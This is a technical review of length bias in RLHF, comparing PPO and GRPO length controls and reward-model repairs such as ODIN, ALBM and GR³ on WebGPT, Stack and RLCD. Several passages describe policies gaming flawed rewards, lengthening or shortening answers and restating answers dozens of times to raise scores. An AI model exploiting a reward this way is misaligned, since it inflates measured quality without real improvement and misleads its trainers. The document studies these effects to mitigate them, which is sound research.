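| Method | WebGPT: tokens, wins over SFT | Stack: tokens, wins over SFT | RLCD: tokens, wins over SFT |
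|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| Normal PPO | 230, 58%* | 257, 58%* | 94, 63%* |
| PPO for length only | 118, 56%* | 252, 59%* | 98, 64%* |
| PPO for length only, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58%* | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57%* | 117, 52% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the SFT model. PPO that rewarded only length gained 6 points on WebGPT, compared with 8 for normal PPO, and gained slightly more than normal PPO on the other two datasets. The reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, added little beyond the effect of length that this judge could detect.

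Training for length must have changed something besides length, because the judge simply liking long answers doesn't explain the results. On WebGPT, length-only PPO answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary SFT answer. The same contrast appears on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but the SFT model would rarely write such text, so repetition makes the KL divergence large. The penalty may push the policy to fill the extra space with fluent detail instead. The runs without a KL penalty support this idea on two datasets, where answers became much longer and won only 53% and 51% of the time. The penalty was also large relative to the length reward. Going from 100 to 156 tokens on WebGPT raises the reward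 by 0.36 points, and at β = 0.04 an extra 9 nats of KL divergence would cancel that gain. This may be why the average stopped at 118 tokens, well short of the target.

In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also compared length-only PPO directly with normal PPO. Length-only PPO won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. On Stack, both models had beaten the weaker SFT model by almost the same margin, which hid the judge's preference for normal PPO in the direct comparison. Stack also had the largest non-length gain, so the two experiments agree.

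A similar experiment in mathematics had no judge that could favour long answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO without telling them whether their solutions were correct. They rewarded correct formatting and length, with the length reward highest at half of the 3,072-token limit and lower on either side. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when the reward checked correctness. Across six models, final accuracy was 92% to 107% of that from correctness training, and the improvement over the starting model was 78% to 123% as large.

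Xin and colleagues interpret their result as showing that superficial rewards can bring real gains when a model already has the ability but uses it badly. Most of the gain came from format, since rewarding it alone took the same model to 51.6%. Unlike a reward model that scores length, the length term also discouraged very long solutions. When Xin and colleagues moved its peak down to a tenth of the limit, solutions kept shrinking during training and exploration suffered.

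### Limiting length during PPO

Singhal and colleagues then tested four interventions on each dataset. They did not raise the KL coefficient above 0.12, because larger values hindered convergence. The omission thresholds were 24 tokens above the length penalty's N, at 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD.

Each cell below gives the average length in tokens, the average reward and the win rate against normal PPO. An asterisk marks a win rate that differs significantly from 50%.

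| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 / −0.45 / 42%* | 203 / 0.05 / 42%* | 59 / 4.40 / 37%* |
| Normal PPO | 230 / 0.25 / 50% | 257 / 0.74 / 50% | 94 / 5.50 / 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128 / −0.05 / 49% | 249 / 0.40 / 46%* | 82 / 5.00 / 41%* |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72 / 5.20 / 44%* |
| KL coefficient of 0.12 | 120 / −0.06 / 45%* | 250 / 0.30 / 45%* | 97 / 5.20 / 43%* |
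| Omission | 127 / −0.13 / 48% | did not converge | did not converge |

Four of the twelve runs failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise during training. The other eight reached a lower reward than normal PPO, and the judge rated six of them significantly worse. All eight still produced longer answers than the SFT model.

Reward scaling and omission on WebGPT are the two exceptions. They cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and 127, with no detectable loss of quality (win rates of 49% and 48%). But scaling kept only 57% of normal PPO's reward gain, and omission kept 46%. The omission run ended just above its threshold of 124 tokens, as expected.

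Singhal and colleagues also tried variants of the length penalty, including one that applied only above a threshold, and saw similar failures. They report that stricter versions generally made it harder for training to converge.

The two versions of the paper describe these runs differently. The first gives the penalised reward as σ(1 − length/N), while the revision also includes the reward model's score. The runs probably used the revised formula. The first formula rewards only brevity, which would make a flat reward curve unsurprising, but it would be unlikely to lengthen answers from 59 to 72 tokens and raise the reward from 4.4 to 5.2, as happened in the RLCD run. The first version also gives a generation limit of 216 tokens for Stack, which is below the omission threshold of 224, so omission could never have applied. The revision gives a limit of 256 tokens.

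### An illustration of what remains without length

A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why taking length out of the reward should weaken training. For answers to one prompt, split the reward into a part that rises linearly with length and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with length:

R = a + b · length + e, with b = ρσ/σ_L.

As before, ρ is the correlation between reward and length, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and σ_L is that of length. The length part has variance b²σ_L², which equals ρ²σ², so the remainder has variance (1 − ρ²)σ².

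| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Variance left, 1 − ρ² | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Standard deviation left | 69% | 84% | 74% |

Even a perfect correction for length would shrink the typical difference in reward between two WebGPT answers by about 31%, while the KL penalty would stay the same. To keep the two in the same proportion, an engineer would have to lower β from 0.04 to about 0.028. The remaining difference also includes the reward model's errors, and much of it may be noise, since the WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5% of the labels.

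Yet 48% of the variation in reward among WebGPT answers was unrelated to length, and PPO achieved only 2.0% of its reward gain at equal length. A likely reason is that length is easy to change. A policy can write more by lowering the probability of ending the answer, whereas a more accurate or better organised answer requires different choices at many tokens, and these choices vary from prompt to prompt. If so, length would account for a larger share of what PPO learns than of the variation in reward.

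The length penalty overcorrects, turning a preference for long answers into one for short answers, when the spread of answer lengths, σ_L, is greater than ρN. This threshold is 72 tokens on WebGPT, 110 on Stack and about 34 on RLCD. The next table shows the effect on WebGPT for different values of σ_L.

| Standard deviation of length (tokens) | Reward variance after the penalty | Correlation of penalised reward with length |
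|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | +0.42 |
| 72 | 48% | 0 |
| 100 | 56% | −0.37 |
| 150 | 109% | −0.75 |

In every row, the part of the reward unrelated to length has the same variance, 48% of the original. Beyond 72 tokens, the total variance grows again only because the penalty adds a new preference for brevity. A policy trained on the last row's reward would receive a strong signal, but most of that signal would push it to write shorter answers.

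Overshooting does not explain the two failed runs well. If answer lengths lie between zero and a cap C and have mean m, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(C − m)). WebGPT had a training cap of 156 tokens and an SFT average of 100, so the maximum is 75 tokens. Overshooting there needs a standard deviation of 72, which would require almost every answer to be either empty or cut off. On Stack the maximum is 104, below the 110 needed. On RLCD, where the penalty converged, the maximum is 76, far above the 34 needed. The standard deviations needed are calculated by assuming that the reward varies as much within a prompt as across a batch. Because σ also includes differences between prompts, the penalty is steeper and overshooting is easier on all three datasets than these figures suggest, but it is probably still easiest on RLCD.

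It is also unclear what Singhal and colleagues counted as failure. Reward correlates with length, so a policy that shortens its answers tends to score lower on the reward model. If they judged convergence by that score, a run could improve on the penalised reward and still look like a failure. The answer lengths from the failed runs would resolve this ambiguity, but their table omits those runs.

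### Where the pattern fits the view

Omission and the length penalty both failed on Stack, where the non-length share of the gain was largest. On WebGPT, where that share was smallest, omission converged without a detectable loss of quality. If length carries most of the gain, limiting it should instead do the most damage on WebGPT and the least on Stack.

Tight limits may partly explain this. The omission threshold on Stack was 21 tokens, or 10%, above the SFT average, so it probably excluded a large share of answers from the first training step onward. The margin was 15 tokens on RLCD and 24 on WebGPT. For the length penalty, Singhal and colleagues report similar patterns with other values of N but don't list them. A looser limit might have allowed the reward to rise, although answers would also have been longer.

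The RLCD run with a KL coefficient of 0.12 is harder to reconcile with this view. Its answers averaged 97 tokens, slightly more than normal PPO's 94, yet its reward was lower and it won only 43% of comparisons. Shorter answers therefore cannot explain the loss. The two converged Stack runs look similar, with losses of 4 and 5 points for answers only 7 or 8 tokens shorter, but they are weaker evidence because evaluation stopped at 256 tokens. Normal PPO had reached that limit, so its answers might have been much longer without it.

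Across the table, larger cuts in length do not predict lower win rates either. The three WebGPT runs removed 102 to 110 tokens and had win rates of 45% to 49%, while the three RLCD runs removed at most 22 tokens and had win rates of 41% to 44%. The datasets differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but some interventions seem to weaken all learning, not just the part that depends on length.

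The amount of reward retained also conflicts with the strongest form of the view. Scaling on WebGPT kept 22% of the growth in length but 57% of the gain in reward. If each extra token added the same reward and length explained 98% of the gain, the two percentages should be much closer. Perhaps the first extra tokens add more reward than later ones, or PPO learned more besides length than the comparison within buckets showed.

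The significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, and PPO results can vary considerably from run to run. The judge may also favour longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and this bias would exaggerate the loss from limiting length.

### Human judges and newer models

An earlier experiment with human judges reached a different result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), PPO trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and the summaries became longer. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time, or about 65% after controlling for length. Length therefore explained roughly a quarter of the model's lead over 50%.

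The reward model in that experiment was also biased towards length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A biased reward model therefore need not produce a policy that improves mainly through length. But the task calls for short text, and the project was far larger than that of Singhal and colleagues. It used thousands of hours of labelling and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, compared with their 32 or so GPU-hours per run.

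Limiting length can still make summaries worse. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which used the same Reddit data, reward whitening shortened summaries and also lowered their win rate with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Reward scaling had a similar outcome on Stack and RLCD, though whitening also acts as a small per-token penalty.

Newer models seem to depend less on longer answers to improve. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash for 1,000 steps with a recent reward model. When they rewarded quality alone, both models' outputs grew by only about 10%, while GLM's average score over three benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 60.3. They then added a bonus for the shorter of the good answers. Outputs ended up about a quarter shorter than before training, at 2,845 tokens for Qwen and 4,904 for GLM. Qwen kept 102% of the gain in quality and GLM kept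 98%.

Training kept nearly all of the improvement while the model wrote less text than at the start, so length cannot have carried most of it. Two other length controls kept between 68% and 76% of the gain at about the same length, so how much of the gain was lost depended heavily on the method. But these token counts include the reasoning before the final answer, which accounted for most of the growth in NVIDIA's run, and the final answers may have shrunk by less than a quarter.

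Two further results support the same conclusion. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a length control let Qwen3-8B's score on a chat benchmark rise from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers grew by seven tokens. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that PPO with length-corrected reward models did not harm Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning or knowledge.

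None of these experiments repeats the length-only test of 2023 with a current model and a current reward model. Singhal and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger models or for richer preference data than the public datasets they used. Their results also suggest that PPO is not the main source of the problem. Direct preference optimisation also lengthened answers on all three datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. And when they trained a new Stack reward model on preference data balanced for length, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, which were shorter than the SFT model's and beat normal PPO's 57% of the time.

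## The view that the reward model is at fault

A second explanation is that the reward model is at fault. If longer answers still score higher, a stronger KL penalty or a per-token penalty only offsets the gain from writing more, and may also limit improvements unrelated to length. On this view, engineers should remove the effect of length from the reward before PPO begins.

The harmlessness experiment of Singhal and colleagues supports this view, since the reward did not favour length and PPO did not lengthen answers. But that reward model was also a poor measure of quality. It agreed with only 68% of held-out labels, and the policy's answers eventually began to look strange.

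### How a reward model comes to rely on length

Singhal and colleagues followed individual preference pairs through five epochs (passes over the data) of reward-model training to find out why reward models learn to favour length from data that favour it only mildly. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the difference over all epochs but the first. A large positive average means that the model confidently ranks the pair as labelled, and a large negative one means that it confidently reverses the ranking.

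Most averages were close to zero, so the reward models learned little from most of the data. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the pairs by this average and calculated how often raters had preferred the longer answer. That share rose steadily from the pairs the model got confidently wrong, where raters had usually chosen the shorter answer, to those it got confidently right, where they had usually chosen the longer one. A small set of easy pairs that fit the rule "longer is better" may therefore shape the scores of all the others. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset on which PPO gained almost nothing when answers of equal length were compared.

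Increasing the reward model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests that the main limit was the labels rather than the model's size.

### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data. Balancing removes pairs until the longer answer is preferred half the time at every length gap. Augmentation adds 25% more pairs, each comparing an answer to the prompt with a good answer to a different prompt, so the model has to learn relevance. Confidence filtering keeps about half of the pairs, chosen by how confidently an earlier reward model ranked them.

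The table lists each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, its correlation with length, and the results of PPO with that model. An asterisk marks a win rate that differs significantly from 50%.

| Dataset | Preference data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Wins over normal PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
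| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Filtered | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44%* |
| Stack | Unchanged | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57%* |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58%* |
| Stack | Filtered | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44%* |
| RLCD | Unchanged | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44%* |
| RLCD | Augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44%* |
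| RLCD | Filtered | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing on Stack is the best evidence for this view because it outperformed normal PPO with answers about a quarter shorter than the SFT model's. No change to PPO itself achieved anything similar. The balanced reward model produced this gain despite being less accurate on held-out pairs than the original, so accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training.

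On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6% after balancing, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing on a test set of about 1,600 pairs and left almost nothing to optimise. Lost data can't explain much of the drop, since longer answers won only 55.7% of the pairs and balancing may have needed to remove little more than a tenth of them. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, by contrast, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

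Data augmentation did not target length, but on WebGPT it halved the reward model's correlation with length without lowering accuracy. After PPO, answers were 139 tokens long instead of 230, with no detectable loss of quality. On RLCD, augmentation also lowered the correlation, but the answers got longer. A reward model's correlation with length therefore does not reliably predict how long the policy's answers will be.

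### How far tuning PPO can go

Chen and colleagues compared repairs to the reward model with changes to PPO much more systematically in *ODIN*. They started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's, in both orders, which gave a win score of

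50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts.

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties scores 70. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, Chen and colleagues did not rank methods by this score alone. They trained many policies with each method, plotted win score against average length to show the trade-off between quality and length, and compared each method's best score at each length. This comparison helps distinguish methods that improve answers from those that only lengthen them.

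The PPO settings in the sweep had these effects:

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.0025 to 0.02 | Larger values held length down but lowered the win score |
| PPO's clipping range ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Smaller values improved the trade-off by about 2.5 points, but only without reward clipping |
| Share of off-policy samples | 0%, 50%, 87.5% | Larger shares gave longer answers and lower win scores near the SFT length |
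| Reward cap c | 2, 4, none | A well-chosen cap raised the win score near the SFT length |
| Length penalty α | 0.00005 to 0.001 | Improved the trade-off, but less than the repaired reward model |

Once Chen and colleagues clipped the reward, the KL coefficient β made little difference at lengths near the SFT model's average of 220 tokens. This agrees with what Singhal and colleagues found.

PPO can collect a large set of answers and update on it in several batches, so later updates use off-policy samples, meaning answers from a slightly older policy. Surprisingly, training on these samples made the new policy write more, even though the older policy should have had less chance to exploit the reward.

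The settings also interacted. With reward clipping, an ε of 0.1 or 0.4 worked better than 0.2, which reverses part of the ranking found without clipping. Chen and colleagues could not find a simple rule for choosing values, and the gains were modest. With 300 prompts, the win score of a single policy has a standard error of about 5 points, so an improvement of 2.5 points is convincing only if it recurs across many runs.

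### A reward model with two heads

To repair the reward model, ODIN changes how it learns. An ordinary reward model converts a prompt and answer into a vector of features, then multiplies this vector by a set of weights, called a head, to get the score. ODIN attaches two heads to the same features, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L. Training combines three losses.

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two heads' outputs, R = r_Q + r_L. It trains this sum to predict which answer raters preferred, but it doesn't determine how much each head contributes.

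The length loss makes that division:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with token count and the quality score not at all. The bars around the first term matter, because without them training could lower the loss by making the quality head favour short answers.

The third loss is |W_Q · W_L|, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would minimise both this loss and its part of the length loss without measuring anything, so ODIN also fixes the scale of the weights. After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the length head and used only r_Q as the reward for PPO.

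A simplified case shows why the split could help. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. If the length head always scores the longer answer 0.66 points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula already gives that answer a 66% chance of winning, so the quality head has to account only for preferences that this rule doesn't explain. When raters chose the shorter answer, the quality head must score it 1.66 points higher to give it a 73% chance of winning. Without the length head, a gap of 1 point would be enough. Pairs that contradict the length rule therefore have a larger effect on the quality score.

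On held-out data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality head relied more on content.

The split by length is less flattering:

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
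| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column contains 66% of the pairs, so these figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. A model that matched every label would do so in 66%. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the excess preference for longer answers, even though its overall correlation with length was almost zero.

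The two measurements can differ because ODIN calculates its training correlation over a batch, which mixes answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still rise with length among answers to the same prompt. Policy training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, so a near-zero correlation across a batch is weaker evidence that the reward has been fixed than it looks.

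### ODIN's policies at equal length

Even this partial repair improved the policies. ODIN reached a higher win score than the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, both with PPO and with ReMax, which has no value network. It did so even though Chen and colleagues also allowed the ordinary model reward clipping and length penalties, and spent more computing time on its search.

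They then picked the best policies at three lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and asked people to compare ODIN's answers with those of policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Eight college students rated answers to 60 prompts, with at least three ratings for each. The students preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, and by a larger margin at the longer ones. They were told to value brevity, but this should not have favoured either method much at matched lengths.

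One example in the paper concerns a LaTeX command that makes a table cell span five rows. ODIN's policy used 96 tokens to explain that the command creates a cell over several lines, though it confused some of the details. The policy with the ordinary reward model used 285 tokens and began by claiming that the command centres a row of five items.

Training hardly changed the model's general abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the starting model scored 32.7%, while the 230-token policies scored 34.6% when trained with ODIN and 33.9% when trained with the ordinary reward model. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed within about a point of the starting model's.

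A better reward gave better answers at the same length, which supports the view that some of the quality lost to length limits is avoidable. But these results do not show that ODIN made length control unnecessary, because the comparison used policies selected for their length from a large set of runs, and β still varied between those runs.

### The accuracy cost of removing length

Later tests of ODIN were less favourable. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and found that both balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy. They argue both methods remove too much of length's influence. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a longer answer, but someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one.

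Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. The third head sets how much the length score counts:

R = r_Q + w(prompt) · r_L.

Length can then matter for some requests and not for others. To test the models, Bu and colleagues divided the WebGPT pairs by whether raters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer was preferred | Errors when the shorter answer was preferred |
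|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Debiasing with ODIN greatly reduced the reward model's error rate on pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer, but raised it by about as many percentage points where they preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell because raters preferred the longer answer more often. This is a real loss if they wanted the extra information, since the debiased model has then lost accurate information about quality. But if length alone impressed them, the labels contain the same bias as the reward model, and successful debiasing should reduce agreement with them.

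Bu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

| Policy | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

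The second-last row is reasonable evidence for ODIN. Its answers were a fifth shorter than the ordinary policy's and nearly as good overall, although they lost more often than they won on questions where raters had chosen the longer answer. Balancing shortened answers too much, to far below the SFT model's length, which is consistent with its poor accuracy on WebGPT in Singhal and colleagues' tests. ALBM's answers were 13% shorter than the ordinary policy's and won more often than they lost in both groups of questions, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain their lead.

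ALBM's advantage in accuracy was less consistent. Its accuracy was slightly below the ordinary reward model's with Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B as base models, and on Stack, but still above ODIN's and balancing's in each case. Bu and colleagues trained policies only in the main setting. In preliminary experiments, they found that some combinations of model and dataset did not produce length exploitation.

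*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that ODIN failed in experiments with reward models that score several attributes of an answer. ODIN's original lead may therefore have depended partly on its data and tuning.

### Corrections beyond a straight line

ODIN and ALBM use the Pearson correlation to measure how reward relates to length, but it detects only linear relations. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, yet a policy that starts with 50-token answers can still raise its reward from 0 to 1 by doubling their length.

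*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of their relation. During reward-model training, a small second network is trained to predict how two answers compare in length from the reward model's internal features. The reward model is trained to rank the answers while making that prediction as hard as possible. Because the second network works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, the method also addresses the weakness of ODIN's batch-wide correlation. According to the paper, the method reduced length bias and improved RLHF results on a range of benchmarks.

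The policy that Bu and colleagues trained with ALBM is evidence that repairing the reward can improve answers and shorten them together. It does not show that the repaired reward has stopped responding to length, and Lamparth and colleagues explain why ordinary tests cannot settle that. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to certify success. If engineers estimate the effect of length on one set of answers and subtract it, the effect is zero on that set by construction. The policy soon writes different answers, on which the same correction may be too small or too large.

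*One Bias After Another* found that efforts to remove length bias can overcorrect even before policy training starts, leaving a reward model that prefers concise wrong answers to correct ones. How training uses the scores also matters. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), policies trained directly on the scores of a length-debiased reward model showed less length bias than policies trained on preference pairs made from the same scores. Converting scores to pairs may let some of the bias back in, because a pair records only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

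### Exploiting a corrected score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested how a policy behaves when its reward is imperfectly corrected. They worked on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. Instead of a reward model, they used a value network, or critic, that had learned during earlier PPO training to estimate whether a solution would be correct. They froze this network and trained the policy on its scores alone, with no KL penalty.

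The scores were biased towards short solutions. Among solutions with the same outcome on the same problem, score and length correlated at −0.43. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points.

To correct the score, Li and colleagues grouped solutions by length and measured how far each group's scores lay above or below the average. They did this separately for correct and incorrect solutions because long solutions were more often wrong, so subtracting the whole trend with length would also have removed real information about correctness. Preference data cannot be separated this way because they contain no independent check of quality to identify answers of equal merit.

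They then trained four policies, each applying a different amount of the correction. For each policy, they calculated the correction's strength by dividing its spread among solutions to one problem by the average score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2% and PPO with correctness labels peaked at 25.0%.

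| Correction strength | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy exploited the remaining length bias in both directions. Without a correction, it wrote shorter solutions. With the full correction, it wrote longer ones until nearly every solution reached the 5,120-token limit. The policy trained with the full correction briefly outperformed the one trained with correctness labels, then declined the most. By the end, its solutions stated their answer 68 times on average, up from fewer than twice at the start.

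A setting of 16% kept length almost stable but brought little lasting improvement. Li and colleagues obtained stable training only when they combined the length correction with a threshold that turned corrected scores above about 0.52 into 1 and all others into 0. A solution above the threshold then gained nothing from a higher score. Three runs with both lasted more than 300 steps, with average length within 13% of its starting value and accuracy close to that of PPO with correctness labels. In a run with the threshold alone, solutions shrank by 20% in 100 steps.

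The threshold works much like reward clipping, which belongs to the optimiser's side of the problem. The experiment therefore counts against the strict claim that a debiased reward makes limits during training unnecessary. However, it is a hard test because no KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Each of the four settings also had only one run, of between 87 and 257 steps. A KL penalty might have slowed the drift in length, but the policy would still have been rewarded for drifting.

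## The view that the penalty is wrongly applied

Even if the reward model has no length bias, a badly designed length penalty can lower quality. When two good answers score almost the same, penalising the longer one may be enough to make training favour the shorter one, even if the longer one is better. On this view, the problem is how engineers combine length with the reward, and limiting length need not lower quality as long as the length term cannot outweigh the quality signal.

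### When length outweighs quality

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes four answers to one prompt. The reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 and gives the longer ones slightly higher scores. An engineer then adds a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − length/400) to each reward.

| Length (tokens) | Quality reward | Advantage | Bonus | Total reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.80 | +1.26 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.40 |
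| 300 | 0.78 | +0.63 | 0.05 | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| 200 | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0.10 | 0.84 | +0.20 |
| 100 | 0.72 | −1.26 | 0.15 | 0.87 | +1.40 |

The best and worst answers differ by 0.08 in quality but by 0.15 in bonus, so the bonus determines the ranking. All four advantages change sign, so training now makes the two best answers less likely and the two worst more likely. The 400-token answer's reward has not changed, but its advantage is now negative because the bonuses raise the group's mean from 0.76 to 0.835. Weng and colleagues call this an advantage sign reversal.

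With a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the penalty would not reverse the signs in this group, but it could do so on another prompt where the answers are closer in quality.

### Multiplying the reward instead of adding to it

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes a different way to combine the two, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). It divides each reward by a factor that grows with length:

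R′ = R / (1 + α · length / mean length),

where the mean is over the answers to the same prompt. An answer of average length keeps 1/(1 + α) of its reward, or 75% at α = 0.33.

To compare this with an additive term, let S be any score that is higher for shorter answers. An additive method uses R + λS as the reward, and a multiplicative one uses R · S. Let μ and σ be means and standard deviations within the group, and σ_RS the covariance of R and S. GRPO then computes these advantages:

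Additive: A = [(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

Multiplicative: A = [μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − σ_RS] / √Var(RS)

In the additive formula, the length term λ(S − μ_S) has the same weight whether an answer is good or bad. If all the answers have the same reward, the quality term disappears and the formula reduces to (S − μ_S)/σ_S. The coefficient λ cancels, so with four equal rewards the lengths in the example would give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 for any positive λ. *APR* (2026), which penalises redundant reasoning, also describes how normalisation neutralises the penalty's coefficient once length causes most of the variation within a group.

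In the multiplicative formula, the reward R multiplies the length term, so an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens and a reward of 0.1, and another has 400 tokens and a reward of 0.5. An additive bonus of 0.5 × (1 − length/400) raises the short answer to 0.575 and leaves the better one at 0.5. GR³ with α = 0.33 gives the short answer 0.10 and the long one 0.31. In the paper's experiments, additive penalties at every strength tested quickly shortened answers and severely reduced performance, while the multiplicative version kept improving the task reward.

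This protection works only between answers to the same prompt. If every answer has the same positive reward R, R cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and the multiplicative formula also becomes (S − μ_S)/σ_S. Length then has as much influence on a prompt where every answer is poor as on one where every answer is good. GR³ also fails to preserve small differences in quality. On the four answers above, with α = 0.33, it produces advantages of −1.28, −0.42, +0.23 and +1.46, so all four signs reverse again.

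With rewards of 0 and 1, GR³ is equivalent to penalising length only in correct answers, a common method in reasoning training. Graded rewards don't divide answers into correct and incorrect, so the GR³ paper tested applying the penalty only above a threshold score. Every threshold tested gave a lower reward than plain GRPO and shortened answers to below the starting model's usual length.

A multiplicative length penalty also works only when rewards are not negative. Dividing a reward of −2 by 1.5 raises it to −1.33, so a bad answer would score higher by being longer. GR³ therefore subtracts a reference answer's score from the reward model's score and passes the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

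### How GR³ chooses its strength

To set α, the method considers a hypothetical answer that has the group's highest reward and average length. Its advantage should not be negative, which requires

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean of the rescaled rewards.

A short trial at the start of training then finds the largest α that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%.

A stricter rule would protect every answer with the highest reward from a negative advantage, but the paper proves that this is impossible in general. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other earns 0. With α = 0.33, the reward for a correct answer of average length falls to 0.75, and the group's mean is about 0.70. A correct answer of twice the average length gets only 0.60, so its advantage is negative. If all the answers are correct, the reward for any answer well above average length falls below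 the mean, however small α is. The method filters out groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward.

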